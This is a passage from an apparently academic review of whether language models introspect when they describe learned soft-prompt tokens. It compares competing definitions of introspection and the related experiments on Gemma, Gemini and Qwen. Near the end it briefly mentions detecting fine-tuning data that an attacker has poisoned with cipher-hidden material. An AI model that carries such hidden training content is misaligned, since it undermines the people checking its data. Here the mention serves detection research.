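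The identifiability proof supports the fourth premise only under a much stricter definition of sameness, in which two prompts lead the model to assign the same probabilities to every answer. Prompts that meet this standard are almost certainly identical. Testing for a match on more measures and more varied questions comes closer to the standard and leaves fewer rival texts. But a text could meet it even if the model did not find that text by consulting the token, so the fifth premise needs separate support.

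Suppose Gemini reads ten of Gemma's answers to requests with the flattery token and writes, "Compliment the user's intelligence." Gemma, asked about its token, writes the same sentence. Both descriptions get the same plug-in score, because the score depends only on the words. But Gemini inferred the rule from examples of Gemma's behavior, and the score can't show whether Gemma did the same. This is a realistic possibility, since Gemini learned most of the concepts from ten examples.

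### Two standards for a self-report

Researchers disagree about what more a self-report needs to count as introspective. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) propose a "lightweight" definition, under which a model's report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state of the model and a causal process links that state to the report.

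Comșa and Shanahan discuss two cases. In one, a Gemini model wrote a poem about elephants and then explained its creative process, claiming to have read the poem aloud several times. It can't have done this, and they conclude that the explanation imitates what human writers say. In the other, a Gemini model wrote a sentence about elephants and judged whether its sampling temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses words, was high or low. At a low temperature, it wrote a plain fact about elephants' size and answered "LOW". At a high temperature, it wrote about hordes stampeding for love and answered "HIGH". They count this as introspection because the temperature affected the sentence, which in turn affected the model's answer.

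Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, object that this definition is too broad. Suppose an experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake. If the person then says they have a fever, the report is accurate and has the right cause, but few people would call it introspection. Song and colleagues instead require a process that gives information about the model's internal states more reliably than any process available to an outsider that uses the same amount of computation or less.

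Philosophers call such an advantage privileged access. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives hunger as an example, since you can know you are hungry without watching your own behavior.

Song and colleagues repeated the temperature test with four models from OpenAI and Google, and varied the kind of sentence they asked for. The models nearly always reported a high temperature when asked for a "crazy" sentence and a low one when asked for a factual sentence, whatever the true setting. They were no better at judging their own temperature than at judging another model's from the same prompt and sentence, and neither kind of judgment was more accurate than guessing.

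*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) had used a related standard, under which a model knows a fact by introspection if it reports the fact correctly and a stronger model with access to the first model's training data does not. They fine-tuned models to predict properties of their own answers, such as whether a number they would give was even or odd, and then trained a second model on the same facts about the first. After this training, Llama 70B predicted its own behavior 17 percentage points more accurately than GPT-4o predicted Llama's. When further fine-tuning changed a model's behavior, its predictions changed to match, although the new training contained no predictions. The advantage in self-prediction disappeared for longer outputs, such as stories.

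*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025), by three of the researchers behind the temperature study, notes that Binder and colleagues' models needed fine-tuning before they showed strong signs of introspection. It also raises the problem that some pairs of models may behave more alike than others to begin with. In its own tests, which used no fine-tuning, a model's judgments about grammar matched its own internal probabilities no better than they matched those of other models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, calls the evidence for privileged access mixed.

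### Learned tokens under each standard

A learned token can meet the causal standard fairly easily because its vector is in the prompt when the model answers, so researchers can change the vector and see whether the description changes too. Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same logic in its experiments with injected concepts. Gemma gave different synonyms for tokens that had started as the same word, so training the vectors affected the answers.

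How the vector affects the description doesn't matter under this standard. If Gemma infers its tone from compliments it has just written, the causal chain is the same as in the temperature case, so a description influenced by the model's own behavior can still qualify. Accuracy is harder to achieve, and "solitary" as a synonym for the "like" token fails because it is inaccurate.

Requiring an advantage over outsiders gives different verdicts.

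| Description | Accurate, and caused by the vector | Better than an outsider could manage |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma calls its tone for the flattery token warm and admiring | Probably | Unlikely, because the training answers are full of praise |
| Gemma offers "solitary" for the "like" token | No, inaccurate | No |
| Gemma offers "detailed" for the long-text token | Probably | Possible, but untested |
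| Qwen names the animal hidden in lists of numbers | Yes, in most runs | Yes, compared with the methods tested |

Binder and colleagues' definition rules out nearly everything Gemma could truthfully say about the seven concepts. A stronger model given the 2,100 training pairs could probably work out that the answers flatter the user or are one sentence long, so the same description from Gemma would not count, however Gemma arrived at it.

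"Detailed" is a better candidate for privileged access under Song and colleagues' definition, because that definition considers how much computation is needed. An outsider who wants to learn what the long-text token does by watching Gemma needs at least one full answer, which averages 1,046 words, whereas Gemma gave the word "detailed" almost at once. But "detailed" scored about zero or below in plug-in evaluation, so the description with perhaps the best claim to privileged access doesn't work as a prompt. The word might also be how Gemma usually describes itself, since its ordinary answers are detailed too.

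The hidden animal comes closest to passing, because every rival method that never named it, except OPRO, had at least as much computation as SALVE. But the comparison can't cover every method, and an outsider might do better with a translator trained on soft prompts. SALVE's search also scores Qwen's sentences against the number lists, so SALVE isn't a plain self-report.

It is also unclear whether a token's vector counts as an internal state, since the model receives it as input, much as it receives an ordinary word. People who explain the word "brief" usually draw on their knowledge of a shared language rather than examine their own minds. Only one model uses the learned token, so that model's explanation may look more private than it is.

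A fairer test would use facts that can't be learned from the training pairs, such as the length of Gemma's own answers, which are shorter than the training examples for both the long-text and the short-text token. Researchers could ask Gemma how long its reply to a new question with the token would be, without letting it write the reply first, and put the same question to a stronger model that had studied many of Gemma's earlier answers with the token. If Gemma predicted its replies better than the stronger model did, it would have an advantage of the kind that Binder and colleagues measured. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) proposes a similar check for another type of self-report, in which a different model is trained to predict the first model's responses. None of the neologism studies discussed here has run such a test.

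### Descriptions that are useful anyway

A description can be useful without being introspective, as long as it is accurate. A learned token is stored as a list of numbers, but people can read, edit and question a text that reproduces its behavior, and they can try that text on another model. Hu and colleagues use recovered prompts to predict what a data set might teach a model before anyone trains on it. Their first results suggest that the method can also detect fine-tuning data in which an attacker has hidden material with a cipher.

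The origin of a description matters when nobody can check the description itself. Song and colleagues value privileged access because it would let people learn about a model without an outside evaluator. A description produced without that access needs checking every time. Descriptions of the likely token can still be checked. If Gemma described such answers as avoiding unusual words, researchers could add an instruction to avoid unusual words to the prompt and measure whether Gemini assigned the answers a higher probability. They could do this without understanding why the instruction worked. If a concept had no such measure, they would have only the model's own description to rely on.
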